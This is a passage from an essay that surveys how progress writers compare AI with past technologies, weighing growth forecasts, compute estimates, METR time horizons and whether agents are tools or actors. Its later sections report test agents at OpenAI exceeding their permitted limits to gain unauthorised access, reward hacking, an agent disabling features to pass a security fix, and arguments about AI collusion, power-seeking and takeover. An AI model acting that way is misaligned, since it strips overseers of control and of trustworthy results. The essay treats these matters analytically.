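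They illustrate the new position with drug development. Many people in the top left corner say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. Someone in the bottom right may answer that AI can speed up drug discovery but that clinical trials will still take years, because of regulation and the risk to patients. Kapoor and colleagues agree with this answer but think people stop there too soon. They want to know what prevents researchers from testing more drugs by computer simulation and how regulators might work differently.

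The example makes their position more attractive but their forecast less certain. The 2025 essay treated slow trials and slow institutions mainly as reasons to expect decades of gradual change. If reformers can shorten the trials, the delay will depend on how well they succeed and cannot be predicted from history. AI could also help improve the simulations, and so might help remove one of the bottlenecks that were supposed to be beyond its reach. Regulators would still have to agree to trust the simulations. It is hard to say how long that would take, and electrification is a poor guide because factory owners in the 1920s needed nobody's approval to move their lathes.

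## Farming, printing and the steam engine as comparisons for AI

Some progress writers think electricity is too small a comparison for AI. They expect AI to change production as deeply as farming or the steam engine did, or to disrupt society as much as the printing press did, but they still see it as part of the same history of technology. If they are right, AI can have a much larger effect than electricity without being different in kind.

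Jason Crawford has worked this out in the most detail. In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, a chapter of his book *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* (2025), he ranks improvements in production by size. A new machine tool is a small improvement, and electric power is large enough to count as a general-purpose technology. He puts changes that reorganise civilisation above both, and he finds only three basic modes of production in human history, which define the stone age, the agricultural age and the industrial age.

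### Three ages and a possible fourth

By Crawford's figures, the world economy grew by less than a hundredth of a percent a year in the stone age, so it took at least 7,000 years or so to double. In the agricultural age it grew by a fraction of a percent a year. At a tenth of a percent, for example, doubling takes about 700 years. Growth in the industrial age has been in single digits, and at 3 percent an economy doubles in 23 years. If the pattern continues, a fourth age would eventually bring sustained growth of 10 percent or more, enough to double the economy in seven years or less. Crawford thinks that only a technology as basic as stone tools, farming or engines could do this, and that AI is the best candidate.

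He expects AI to automate much mental work and help with most of the rest, as engines did with physical work. He doesn't think this requires superintelligence, or an AI that can do everything. Machines transformed the world long ago, though they still can't do every job that horses did.

AI could speed up growth by removing labour as a limit on production. Land limited production in the agricultural age, and labour and capital limit it now. If a firm buys more machines but hires nobody, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because somebody has to run it. If AI can run the machines, doubling capital doubles output. Economists write this as output = A × K, where A is the level of technology and K is capital. The formula doesn't include the number of workers, so population no longer limits growth.

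Three ages contain only two transitions, which is very little to extrapolate from. Crawford says the simplest model that fits the long record has the growth rate rising in proportion to the size of the economy, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If one doubling takes 16 years, the next takes 8 and the one after that 4, and the economy becomes infinite within 32 years. Crawford knows this is impossible and that the model has to fail at some point, but the record doesn't show where.

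The shorter record since 1600 suggests something quite different. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) points out that North America has changed beyond recognition over that time, yet its growth rate was very far from 2 percent in remarkably few years. He admits that he can't fully explain this, and he advises anyone else who can't explain it not to be confident in a forecast far from 2 percent. This is good advice for the next few years, but it is a weaker argument against Crawford, because Cowen's record covers little more than the industrial age, and steady growth within one age can't show whether another is about to begin. By 1600, growth had already been steady for much longer than the period Cowen covers, and it still sped up in the industrial age.

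Growth may not reach double digits soon even if Crawford is right. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities has already started. They still consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so Crawford could agree with them.

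### A hundred assistants for every American

Crawford illustrates the fourth age with a calculation. A labourer's muscles deliver about 100 watts, and Americans use about 10 kilowatts of energy each, a hundred times as much. It is as if each American had 100 servants doing manual work day and night. (This somewhat overstates the work machines do, because it compares the output of muscles with the energy machines take in, much of which they lose as heat.) In the intelligence age, each person would also have 100 assistants doing mental work.

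To estimate when each American could have a hundred assistants, Crawford puts the computing power of a human brain at about one petaflop per second, or a million billion calculations a second. At the end of 2024, the world's Nvidia chips had a combined power of about 3.9 million petaflops per second, and the total was doubling every ten months. Crawford assumes that the United States accounts for about 40 percent of the world's use, or nearly 1.6 million petaflops per second. A hundred assistants for each of 340 million Americans would need 34 billion, so the country's capacity has to grow about 22,000-fold. That takes between 14 and 15 doublings, or 12 years, so Crawford's date of roughly 2037 is correct on these assumptions.

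The American share of the chips makes little difference to the date, which would come ten months sooner if the share were 80 percent and ten months later if it were 20 percent. Even if a brain did a hundred times as much computing as he supposes, the date would be only five or six years later. The doubling time matters much more. If it lengthened to two years, the date would be about 2053.

So far the pace has held up. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, although it grew much faster in 2023. Energy may be a harder limit. In January 2026 Epoch counted more than 15 million "H100 equivalents" in the world, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An H100 is an Nvidia chip that does roughly a petaflop per second, so in Crawford's terms each one equals one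 brain. Together they needed over 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts each. At that rate, 100 assistants would use 67 kilowatts, nearly seven times the power an average American now uses for all purposes. Crawford expects engineers to respond to an energy shortage with more efficient chips. Chips would have to become nearly 70 times as efficient to run each person's 100 assistants on one kilowatt.

A chip with the raw power of a brain is also not enough to make an assistant. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the growth economist Chad Jones, who remarks that an ordinary desk computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Crawford would not dispute this, since he says the transition will be more complex than building data centres. The year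 2037 is best read as a date for the hardware alone.

### Why Crawford expects the change to take decades

Crawford bases his expectation mostly on the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical one in 1712 to pump water out of mines. In Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024), Crawford says that someone who saw it might have correctly predicted that engines would one day drive factories, ships and carriages and make horses obsolete. But that person might have been surprised to find farmers still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. Engines took more than fifty years to become common in factories and about a hundred to move ships and trains.

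Much of the delay came from the engine itself. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, so it could drive a pump but not turn a grindstone. For a while the best way to run a factory on steam was to pump water upstream and let it flow back over a water wheel. The engine also burned so much fuel that it was economical only where energy was cheap, as at a coal mine, and it was far too heavy to move itself. Steam engines remained too heavy for most farms, where they damaged the soil, so most farms could not use tractors until the internal combustion engine arrived in the early twentieth century. Meanwhile, railways increased the demand for horses, which were needed to carry goods from the station to the farm. An American agricultural census described this increase as somewhat surprising in 1860.

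In October 2024 Crawford thought AI was at a similar stage. It was good at some jobs, such as helping programmers, but not reliable enough for others. It had little memory and could barely plan or check facts. He expected these faults to disappear with time. He noted that farming had taken thousands of years to spread, at about a kilometre a year, and that industry had taken centuries. He guessed that AI would take decades.

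This is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, based on continuing a sequence in which each transition is roughly ten times as fast as the one before. The history of steam is also weaker evidence than it looks. Inventors spent generations making engines lighter and more efficient. By Crawford's own account, AI models took only about six years to go from writing coherent paragraphs in 2019 to beating 99 percent of human competitors in a programming contest. If steam spread slowly mostly because the engine itself needed improvement, AI may spread much faster. The better comparison is with the parts of the transition to steam that depended on changes to everything around the engine. Such changes were needed again when factories installed electric motors.

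Another reason Crawford expects the transition to take decades is that people have to begin every transition with the methods of the age they are leaving. For now, he says, people still have to adapt AI to each new use, so the change happens at human speed. By saying "for now", he leaves open the possibility that AI could do more of this work later, which would speed up the transition partway through, so it could take two decades or eight.

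### From manager to board of directors

As AI does more of the work, Crawford expects people to move up into management. A programmer will lead a team of AI programmers, a writer will edit what AI journalists produce, and a scientist will direct a laboratory of AI scientists. When AI can do those management jobs too, he expects many more people to run companies. Running one will take less skill than it does today, because managers won't have to recruit, motivate or retain AI workers, or deal with resentment over promotions.

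Eventually AI may be good enough to be a chief executive. Crawford points out that chief executives still answer to a company's owners and its board of directors, which sets goals and checks whether managers meet them. "Humanity will be the board of directors for the economy and the world," he writes. He thinks people should do this job actively, by questioning AI's advice, checking facts for themselves, auditing the systems that act on their own and replacing those that do badly.

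Overseers don't lose their role just because AI outperforms them. Directors often supervise executives who understand the business better than they do, and a patient can change doctors without knowing any medicine. A manager's intelligence also doesn't determine what the owner wants.

The more serious objection is that people might keep the title but lose the influence, even if no AI rebels. Crawford quotes a paper by Kulveit and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment*, which warns that AI may work on a scale "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". Laws might also become incomprehensible, and people could become unable to command resources or affect what happens.

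Crawford replies that people have had this fear before. In 1965 the futurist Alvin Toffler warned that change was coming so fast that it would overwhelm many people, but Crawford argues that technology also helps people deal with the change it causes. He says AI can explain the law, which is already incomprehensible to anyone who can't afford a lawyer. AI systems can also check one another, for example by testing each other's code or debating a question before a panel of AI judges. Crawford acknowledges that these checks would fail if the systems colluded, since an AI might not report a copy of itself. He therefore wants many different models in use, with none dominant.

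This is a decent answer as long as people can tell good results from bad. A board that can't follow the accounts can hire auditors, and it is safer with several than with one, but the directors still need some way to judge the auditors. They can see whether a bridge stands up or a drug works, but they would have to take the auditors' word on a decision whose effects take thirty years to appear. Competition also makes it harder to follow Crawford's advice to dive into the details, because a company whose directors insist on understanding each decision will lose business to one that lets its AI decide at once, and will lose more as AI gets faster.

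Ownership may also protect people less than Crawford hopes. Workers can bargain today because employers need them. In Crawford's fourth age, growth can continue without limit because production no longer needs labour, which would also end workers' bargaining power. They would still have their votes and whatever they owned. Crawford says that "we will still be owners", but many people own very little, and a company's board answers to its shareholders, not to everyone who lives nearby.

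Crawford says a good outcome is not automatic. He gives the example of students who use ChatGPT for homework without guidance and learn less because it does the work for them. He wants developers to design AI for people who manage and learn, and says that otherwise "we may well be disempowered". This is a large concession for someone who compares AI with the steam engine, because nobody in 1800 had to plan how people would stay in charge of steam engines. In Crawford's account, people keep the power to decide only if they work at it, so his case that AI is continuous with history depends partly on what people choose to do.

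### Cowen and the printing press

Tyler Cowen chose a different precedent, the printing press, to argue that people can foresee little. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a March 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he wrote that nearly all living Americans had spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", in which their country dominated much of the world and no technology changed life radically. He thought AI was about to end that technological calm and that hardly anyone was ready.

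Cowen argued that nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea what they would lead to. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it may also have contributed to the wars of religion, and it later spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Cowen would still take the press "in a heartbeat" if he were redoing history. He concluded that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI either, and that the right attitude is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He particularly distrusted long arguments for doom. He thought people get gloomier the longer they talk, because it is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a complicated future might hold together.

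He nonetheless wanted society to "take the plunge". The calm was ending anyway, he said, so people might as well get something in return. If Americans waited, China might take the lead, and he saw no prospect of an international agreement. He supported work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and had funded some of it.

Cowen's verdict on the press relies on hindsight. He knows that the wars of religion ended and that science carried on. If people in 1450 were as ignorant of the future as Cowen says, they had no basis for the same confidence.

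Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody knows what will happen, it will be fine. Suppose astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but few people would find that reassuring. Listing 99 harmless reasons for the visit wouldn't show that the chance of an attack was 1 percent, because the possibilities aren't equally likely and a clever person can always add more.

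Alexander also considered whether Cowen might be relying on a reference class of past inventions. People have made about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming and none killed everyone, so perhaps AI won't either. Alexander answered that about a dozen times, a more intelligent species has followed an earlier human or near-human one, and each time the earlier one died out. The first class suggests a risk of about 0 percent and the second about 100 percent. Choosing between them requires deciding whether AI is more like an invention or a successor species, which is the question the comparison was supposed to answer. At the time, Alexander estimated a 33 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction.

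He is right that uncertainty doesn't imply safety, but it doesn't imply any particular level of danger either. His suggestion that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 percent chance has the same flaw as the list of 99 harmless visits. The rule gives extinction a one-half chance if the possible outcomes are "AI kills everyone" and "it doesn't", but a one-third chance if they are extinction, riches and business as usual.

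Alexander's reply is less effective against Cowen's argument that standing still was never an option. That argument holds even if AI is dangerous, as long as the alternatives are no better. But comparing them means judging how dangerous each one is, and Cowen had just written that nobody can do this.

### What Cowen has said since

Cowen has since become more willing to forecast, at least about the economy. In the 2025 essay he had already forecast an extra half a percentage point of growth a year, which he called very much a guess. He is not pessimistic about the technology. He defers to AI researchers on how good AI will get and to people who study diffusion on how fast it will spread.

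Cowen's main argument is that the better AI becomes, the more everything else holds it back. If AI produced many ideas for new drugs, for example, slow approval would delay them. In some kinds of work, the weakest member determines how well a team does, as when basketball players keep attacking the worst defender. Cowen expects that member increasingly to be a human. He told *The Economist* that the limit could be energy, regulation, data, sluggish institutions or "human stupidity" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, 2025).

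At the 2024 Progress Conference, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that a farmer in 2000 BC could have used Cowen's argument about bottlenecks to rule out the Industrial Revolution, after which growth was many times faster. Cowen answered that he and the farmer would agree that it was going to take a long time. That is a fair answer, because the farmer would have been right for well over three thousand years. But he would eventually have been wrong, and he could not have used the argument to predict when.

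Cowen told Patel that half a percentage point of extra growth a year would "transform the entire world" over 30 or 40 years, which seems overstated. An economy that grows by 2.5 percent a year instead of 2 percent is about 16 percent larger after 30 years than it would otherwise have been, and 22 percent larger after 40. That is worth having, but it is roughly the gap between two neighbouring rich countries. If AI transforms the world at that rate of growth, most of the change will have to be in things that national accounts measure badly, such as longer lives or who holds power.

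In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, Cowen (2026) told an audience at Google DeepMind in July 2026 that people will have to rebuild all human institutions, which he called the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken. He thinks two-thirds of the well-paid, rule-following professionals who run much of London could lose their position within 20 to 25 years. Some people he knows at Anthropic believe AI will spread within "a year or two". He expects it to take longer than that, but less time than electricity did. He is still broadly agnostic about how such a large change will go, and added that anyone who is agnostic "ought to be worried". In this talk he was worried about politics and displaced elites rather than extinction.

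Cowen is much less patient with people who do fear extinction. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, August 2026), he told them to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts, contracts that pay out when share prices fall. The journalist Tom Chivers had objected that he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, with some risk that it would kill everyone, which would make the money useless. Cowen answered that most disasters would have alarming early stages, when holders could cash in their puts. Since almost none of them buy puts, he suspects that people who fear extinction expect, deep down, that things will turn out all right.

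This argument proves little, because it works only for a disaster slow enough to frighten investors first, and even then the winner gets the money shortly before it becomes useless. People also fail to insure themselves against many things they sincerely fear. Cowen's guess about what his opponents really believe also fits poorly with his 2023 view that nobody could know how AI would turn out.

Cowen's argument about bottlenecks is much better, but it addresses only AI's benefits. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, agrees that weak links will delay the large gains, because nearly all of them must be fixed before growth speeds up. He adds that the same weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner, because someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one, for instance by using an AI that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. So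 growth could stay near 2.5 percent for decades, as Cowen expects, without AI being any safer.

### Writing, markets and bureaucracies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), who write from outside the progress movement, also compare AI to printing. Their *Science* paper, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, groups large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know, and argues that steam and electricity are the wrong precedents. A market price sums up the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers who never meet, and leaves out most of the detail. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on thousands of earlier applicants.

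This comparison is useful for Crawford's problem of oversight. Nobody fully understands a modern market either, but people have learned to live with markets and partly control them through deposit insurance and securities regulators, as they dealt with print through editors, peer review and libel law. Farrell and colleagues stress that none of these arose on its own and that all needed constant revision. They also describe a failure, in which central banks reduced the financial system to a few key variables, paid little attention to housing, and missed the trouble that led to the 2008 crisis.

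Farrell and colleagues are less convincing when they say that large models, like library card catalogues, are not agents, and that making the models bigger won't change this. They wrote that in March 2025, and allowed that other AI systems might become agents one day. In July 2026 Cowen described a job advertisement from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, for one person who would use AI agents to do the work of an entire think tank. He thought this was probably possible already. The models behind such agents still learn from what other people have written, as Farrell and colleagues say, but the agents can take on a job and carry it out, which a card catalogue cannot do.

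## AI agents and the difference between a tool and an actor

An AI agent, as the term is now used, is a large language model combined with a fairly simple program that runs it over and over. The model can't take on a job by itself, any more than a library catalogue can. Progress writers disagree about whether the model and program together are still a tool, partly because they mean different things by "agent".

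### From predicting text to pursuing a goal

A large language model is a statistical model of text. Given some words, it calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. A program can add that word to the text and run the model again, and by repeating this it can produce whole essays. Crawford (2026) says in *As we may vibe* that this produced artificial intuition, not full artificial intelligence. Early models could only give an immediate answer. They could not check their work or follow a procedure, even one as simple as long addition.

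By 2022 people had found that ending a question with "Let's think step by step" greatly improved the mathematical reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-3. The model then wrote out the intermediate steps, which became part of the text it used to predict the answer. Developers later built this into "reasoning" models, which write intermediate steps on a scratchpad before they reply.

A model with a scratchpad still only answers questions. To turn it into an agent, a programmer adds a goal, some tools and a loop. A tool is anything the model can operate by writing a command, such as a web search or a program that runs code. Suppose the goal is to repair a web page that won't load. The model writes a plan that starts with reading the error log, and the program running the loop fetches the log and adds it to the text. The model then writes a corrected line of code and a command to test it. If the test fails,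 the program adds the error message to the text, and the model writes a new plan. The loop continues until the test succeeds or the agent reaches a limit on time or cost.

The goal in this arrangement is a sentence that somebody typed. The model had no such goal before and will work towards a different one if somebody types a different sentence. So the question of whether AI has goals can have one answer for the model and another for the whole system.

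Programmers saw early on how to build such a loop, but the first results were poor. Crawford calls experiments such as AutoGPT, from March 2023, "toys". The models weren't intelligent enough, could take in too little text at once, and lost track of what they were doing. Over the next two years AI developers trained models to use tools and let them take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. By late 2025 some software developers were leaving all their coding to agents. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls November 2025 an inflection point for coding agents. The basic design was the same as in 2023, so it is hard to say when a tool became an actor.

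### Crawford as a manager of agents

Crawford used to be a software engineer and start-up founder, but he had not had time to program for several years. In early 2025 he used AI to write a script that made charts from his exercise logs, but he had to direct the code in detail. A year later he could describe what he wanted and leave the programming to Claude Code. His essay covers six weeks of working this way, during which he made a to-do list app, a program that checks whether his organisation's websites are working, and a game to teach his young daughter two-digit addition.

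Crawford found the agents very clever but unprofessional, like engineers fresh out of college. When he suggested writing a specification first, Claude replied that this sounded like too much process, and he agreed to skip it. The app worked well at first but then became buggy, and he discovered that the agent had not been writing automated tests, a basic practice in software. He began to train his agents with "skills", short documents that each describe one technique and that an agent opens only when it needs them. Claude drafted new skills and Crawford reviewed them. He compares the experience to having a highly trainable employee.

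Once he had three or four agents working at the same time, reviewing their work and deciding what they should do next took all his attention. He was delighted that his projects now advanced as fast as he could make decisions, but this also meant that he was what limited their pace, much as Cowen would predict.

Crawford predicted that AI would move people up into management, and he thinks this is now happening to software engineers. His experience is good evidence that an expert can manage agents on projects where mistakes do little harm. He says he could do it only because he had spent almost twenty years in the industry, and he expects people without that background to get stuck on bugs and confusing designs.

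His next forecast fits less well with the idea of people as managers. In March 2026 he thought teams of agents would work like a complete software firm within a year or so. One agent would interview the client, and others would draw the designs, plan the work, write the code and review it. The person would be a client rather than a manager, and would need only a vague idea at the start. Clients choose what they want and can refuse to pay, but they often can't judge the work, just as most people who hire a builder can't tell whether the right steel is behind the plaster. If Crawford is right about the timing, the management job he enjoyed so much may not last long.

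The biggest limitation Crawford found was memory. An agent starts each session with no memory of the last and has to read its notes. Claude's file on Crawford was about 400 words long, and a human assistant who had talked to him as much would know him far better. Forgetting also makes it harder for an agent to be an actor, because it is hard to have projects of your own if you forget them between sessions. Notes partly solve the problem, and Crawford expects developers to remove the limitation eventually.

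### What time horizons measure

The best-known measure of agents comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR hires skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The task length at which the predicted chance is one half is the model's 50 percent time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. If t is the time a human takes and h is the time horizon, the curve has the form

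chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If β is 1, the agent has an 80 percent chance on a task a quarter as long as its horizon, and a 20 percent chance on a task four times as long.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people, though it is often misread as how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do everything a person can do in two hours. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

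When Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours and its successor, Opus 4.6, about twelve. METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test such models, so the twelve-hour estimate had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. It therefore put together a harder set, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

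In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low. METR has changed the tasks since then, so its November results are not a clean test of her guess.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent however the analysis treated uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours,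 though both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the recent gains more impressive than the early ones.

A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work, with clear instructions and usually an automatic check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon for real work was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, according to Faisal's summary. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, for the same models. Some of the tasks employees gave to AI may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. But short horizons fit Crawford's experience well, since he would have been much less busy if he could have left each agent alone with half a day's work.

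METR has begun to test models' judgement too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new evaluations for its own researchers, who judged none of the evaluations useful. The newest models came close to an acceptable standard, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the harder tests and said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

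### Three meanings of agency

A time horizon measures how hard a job an agent can do by itself, but not what else the agent might try to do or how much people let it decide. Progress writers call all three "agency," and they often switch between them without noticing.

Autonomy is the ability to work without step-by-step direction, which Crawford's coding agents have. Unintended goals are aims a system pursues that its makers didn't intend. Power is hard-to-revoke control over what happens to money, buildings or people. A system can have any of these without the others. A cruise missile has autonomy after launch, but it has no goals its makers didn't intend. A small child has many goals its parents didn't intend, but almost no power. A formula that a bank uses to grant mortgages has considerable power over people's lives, but it can't plan.

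Crawford's account of people as managers requires AI to have autonomy, since a manager supervises something that can act on its own. It also assumes that AI's unintended goals will be mild enough for ordinary supervision to handle, as they are with most employees.

### Andreessen: AI has no wants

Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023) was meant to dispel fears about AI, according to his investment firm's introduction to *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023). In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, Andreessen describes AI as mathematics and code that people build, own, use and control. "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", he writes, because it is not alive, and it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He thinks the greatest risk is that China will dominate AI and the West will not.

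According to Fortune (2023), Andreessen said AI might be the most powerful technology ever, but is still only a "technical development" that responds to prompts. He therefore allows that AI may have a larger effect than earlier technologies but denies that it is different in kind.

Andreessen's argument is meant to rule out unintended goals, but whether a system is alive has little to do with whether it pursues them. A chess program is not alive and presumably wants nothing, but its opponent still has to assume that it is trying to win, in the sense that it will find another route to checkmate if the first three are blocked. An agent running in a loop behaves similarly over a much wider range of tasks. Andreessen could reply that the agent is still working towards a goal that a person typed in. That would be a better argument than the one about toasters, but we have to test whether agents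 stick to the goals people give them.

Andreessen was writing three months after AutoGPT's release, when agents were not yet useful for serious work. "Responds to prompts" was then a fair description of nearly every AI product on sale. A coding agent still responds to prompts, but one prompt can now start several hours of work in which the agent makes many decisions that nobody specified.

### Buterin: AI is a new type of mind

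In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin published *My techno-optimism*, a 10,000-word response to Andreessen's "techno-optimist manifesto" (Fortune, 2023). Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, wrote that the essay brought together many ideas that people often think are in tension. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it even by a decade is very harmful, but he makes an exception for AI, which he calls "fundamentally different".

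Buterin thinks AI is a new type of mind that could overtake human minds and become "the new apex species on the planet". He compares it to the origin of life, the rise of multicellular organisms, humans surpassing monkeys and, perhaps, the Industrial Revolution, when machines surpassed human strength. The Industrial Revolution doesn't support his view much, because it is the only one of the four in which humans were surpassed, and they stayed in charge. People who think AI is just another technology compare it to contraception, aeroplanes, guns, the printing press and the wheel, and point out that pessimists about those inventions were wrong.

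Buterin's arguments about where this could lead depend on different kinds of agency. His argument about extinction requires an AI to have both unintended goals and power. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and nobody able to switch the AI off, so a superintelligent AI with the wrong goal might take the resources and remove the people. Buterin admits the argument is speculative and involves many steps, but he takes it seriously because it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny.

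Buterin's argument about competition holds even if AI has no unintended goals. Suppose AI always obeys but makes better decisions than people. Any country that lets AI run things will outperform one whose people insist on deciding for themselves, so people everywhere end up handing over control. Buterin thinks they would then be something like pets, even if comfortable. He gives the example of Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, in which kindly machines run a rich civilisation and humans have little of importance left to do. He also worries about dictators. Today a dictator needs thousands of people to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. Robots that obey perfectly would remove this check. This danger comes from the robots' autonomy alone, since the power and the bad intentions both belong to a human.

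Even if Andreessen is right that AI wants nothing, he has answered only the argument about extinction. A perfectly obedient AI could still leave most people with no say, either because a few people command it or because anyone who overrules it falls behind competitors who don't. The weak point in Buterin's competition argument is its assumption that nobody can stop the race. Governments often make rules that bind all competitors at once, such as limits on how many hours a pilot may fly. Such rules would be much harder to make between countries, where Buterin expects competition to matter most.

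### Narayanan and Kapoor: people keep the power

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that people and organisations will keep control could hold even if AI has goals of its own. A company can let an agent buy supplies up to a spending limit without giving it the bank account password, and the limit works just as well if the agent's goals favour spending more.

Narayanan and Kapoor, like Buterin, expect people to choose to hand over a great many tasks to AI. They disagree with him about how free those choices will be. If a law firm's rivals let agents settle cases in an hour, its partners can still insist on reading everything themselves, but they may lose their clients. If each firm gives in to that pressure, lawyers will stop reading settlements without anyone having decided that the whole profession should. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that power doesn't pass to AI simply because AI becomes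 more capable, but this is less reassuring if people have strong reasons to give it away.

For now, the gap between METR's test tasks and real work supports the writers who see AI as a tool, because an employer has little reason to give authority to an agent that needs checking every few minutes. If the gap closes, the case for seeing AI as a tool will have to rely more on laws and institutions.

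### When test agents went beyond their limits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating exceeded their permitted limits and gained unauthorised access to some of the company's research systems. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, links to OpenAI's report on the breach.

Someone who shares Jack Clark's view that AI systems are "creatures" can read this as an early sign of AI becoming an actor, since nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to do it. It also fits Buterin's argument that a system with almost any goal will tend to acquire resources that help it, including access that nobody has offered.

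Someone who thinks of AI as software can call an agent's unwanted behavior a fault and object to describing it in human terms, since programs have always done what people told them to do rather than what people meant. Willison relays a harmless example from developers who used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review of their product. Everything stopped working, because Astra had "made the insecure things secure by turning them off". Nobody would call this a rebellion, and such failures are common enough that METR routinely checks its test runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended.

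How the agents behave after a repair can help decide between the two readings. An ordinary bug stays fixed. If OpenAI closes the gap and its agents then keep within their limits in new situations, "fault" will be an adequate description. If they overstep in other ways whenever it would help them finish a task, it will be simpler and more accurate to say that they have a goal their makers did not intend, whatever is or isn't going on inside them. One breach isn't enough to tell which reading is right. In the meantime, it makes sense on either reading to give agents no more access than they need.

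Neither reading implies that the agents had much power. They were running on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could switch them off.

### Companies and states as precedents

People have long lived with powerful actors that are not human beings. In 1651 Thomas Hobbes called the state an artificial man. A company can own property, sign contracts, sue people and outlive its founders. The East India Company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants who wanted to trade in spices. It went on to govern much of India, with its own army, until the British government took over in 1858.

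The East India Company had all three kinds of agency. It had autonomy, because its officers in India were months away from London by sea and had to act without waiting for orders. It acquired goals that its founders had not intended, and it had power over millions of people. So an AI with all three would not be the first such actor people had made. We can also learn from how people have restrained companies and states, through charters, audits, courts, elections and competition law. These methods work, but they can be slow. The East India Company ruled large parts of India for about a century before Britain ended its rule.

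AI agents work faster than companies. In 2026 Amazon's cloud computing business released a program that lets developers test their software without a paid account. A large number of agents wrote it, and Willison (2026) reports that they made 29,684 changes to the code in the first three weeks, or nearly one a minute, day and night. A board of directors that meets every quarter can supervise a company because the employees also need weeks to do anything large. The board would have to supervise agents like these through other software or look only at the results.

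Agents are also easier to copy than employees. A company that wants to double in size has to hire and train people, and the new people will not be exactly like the old ones. Someone with enough computer chips can start a thousand copies of a good agent in an afternoon. Training is just as easy to share. Crawford notes that people publish their skills documents and that marketplaces for them exist, so a lesson one person writes down can improve agents everywhere. But copies also share their faults, so a thousand of them might all make the same mistake on the same day, which a thousand employees would rarely do.

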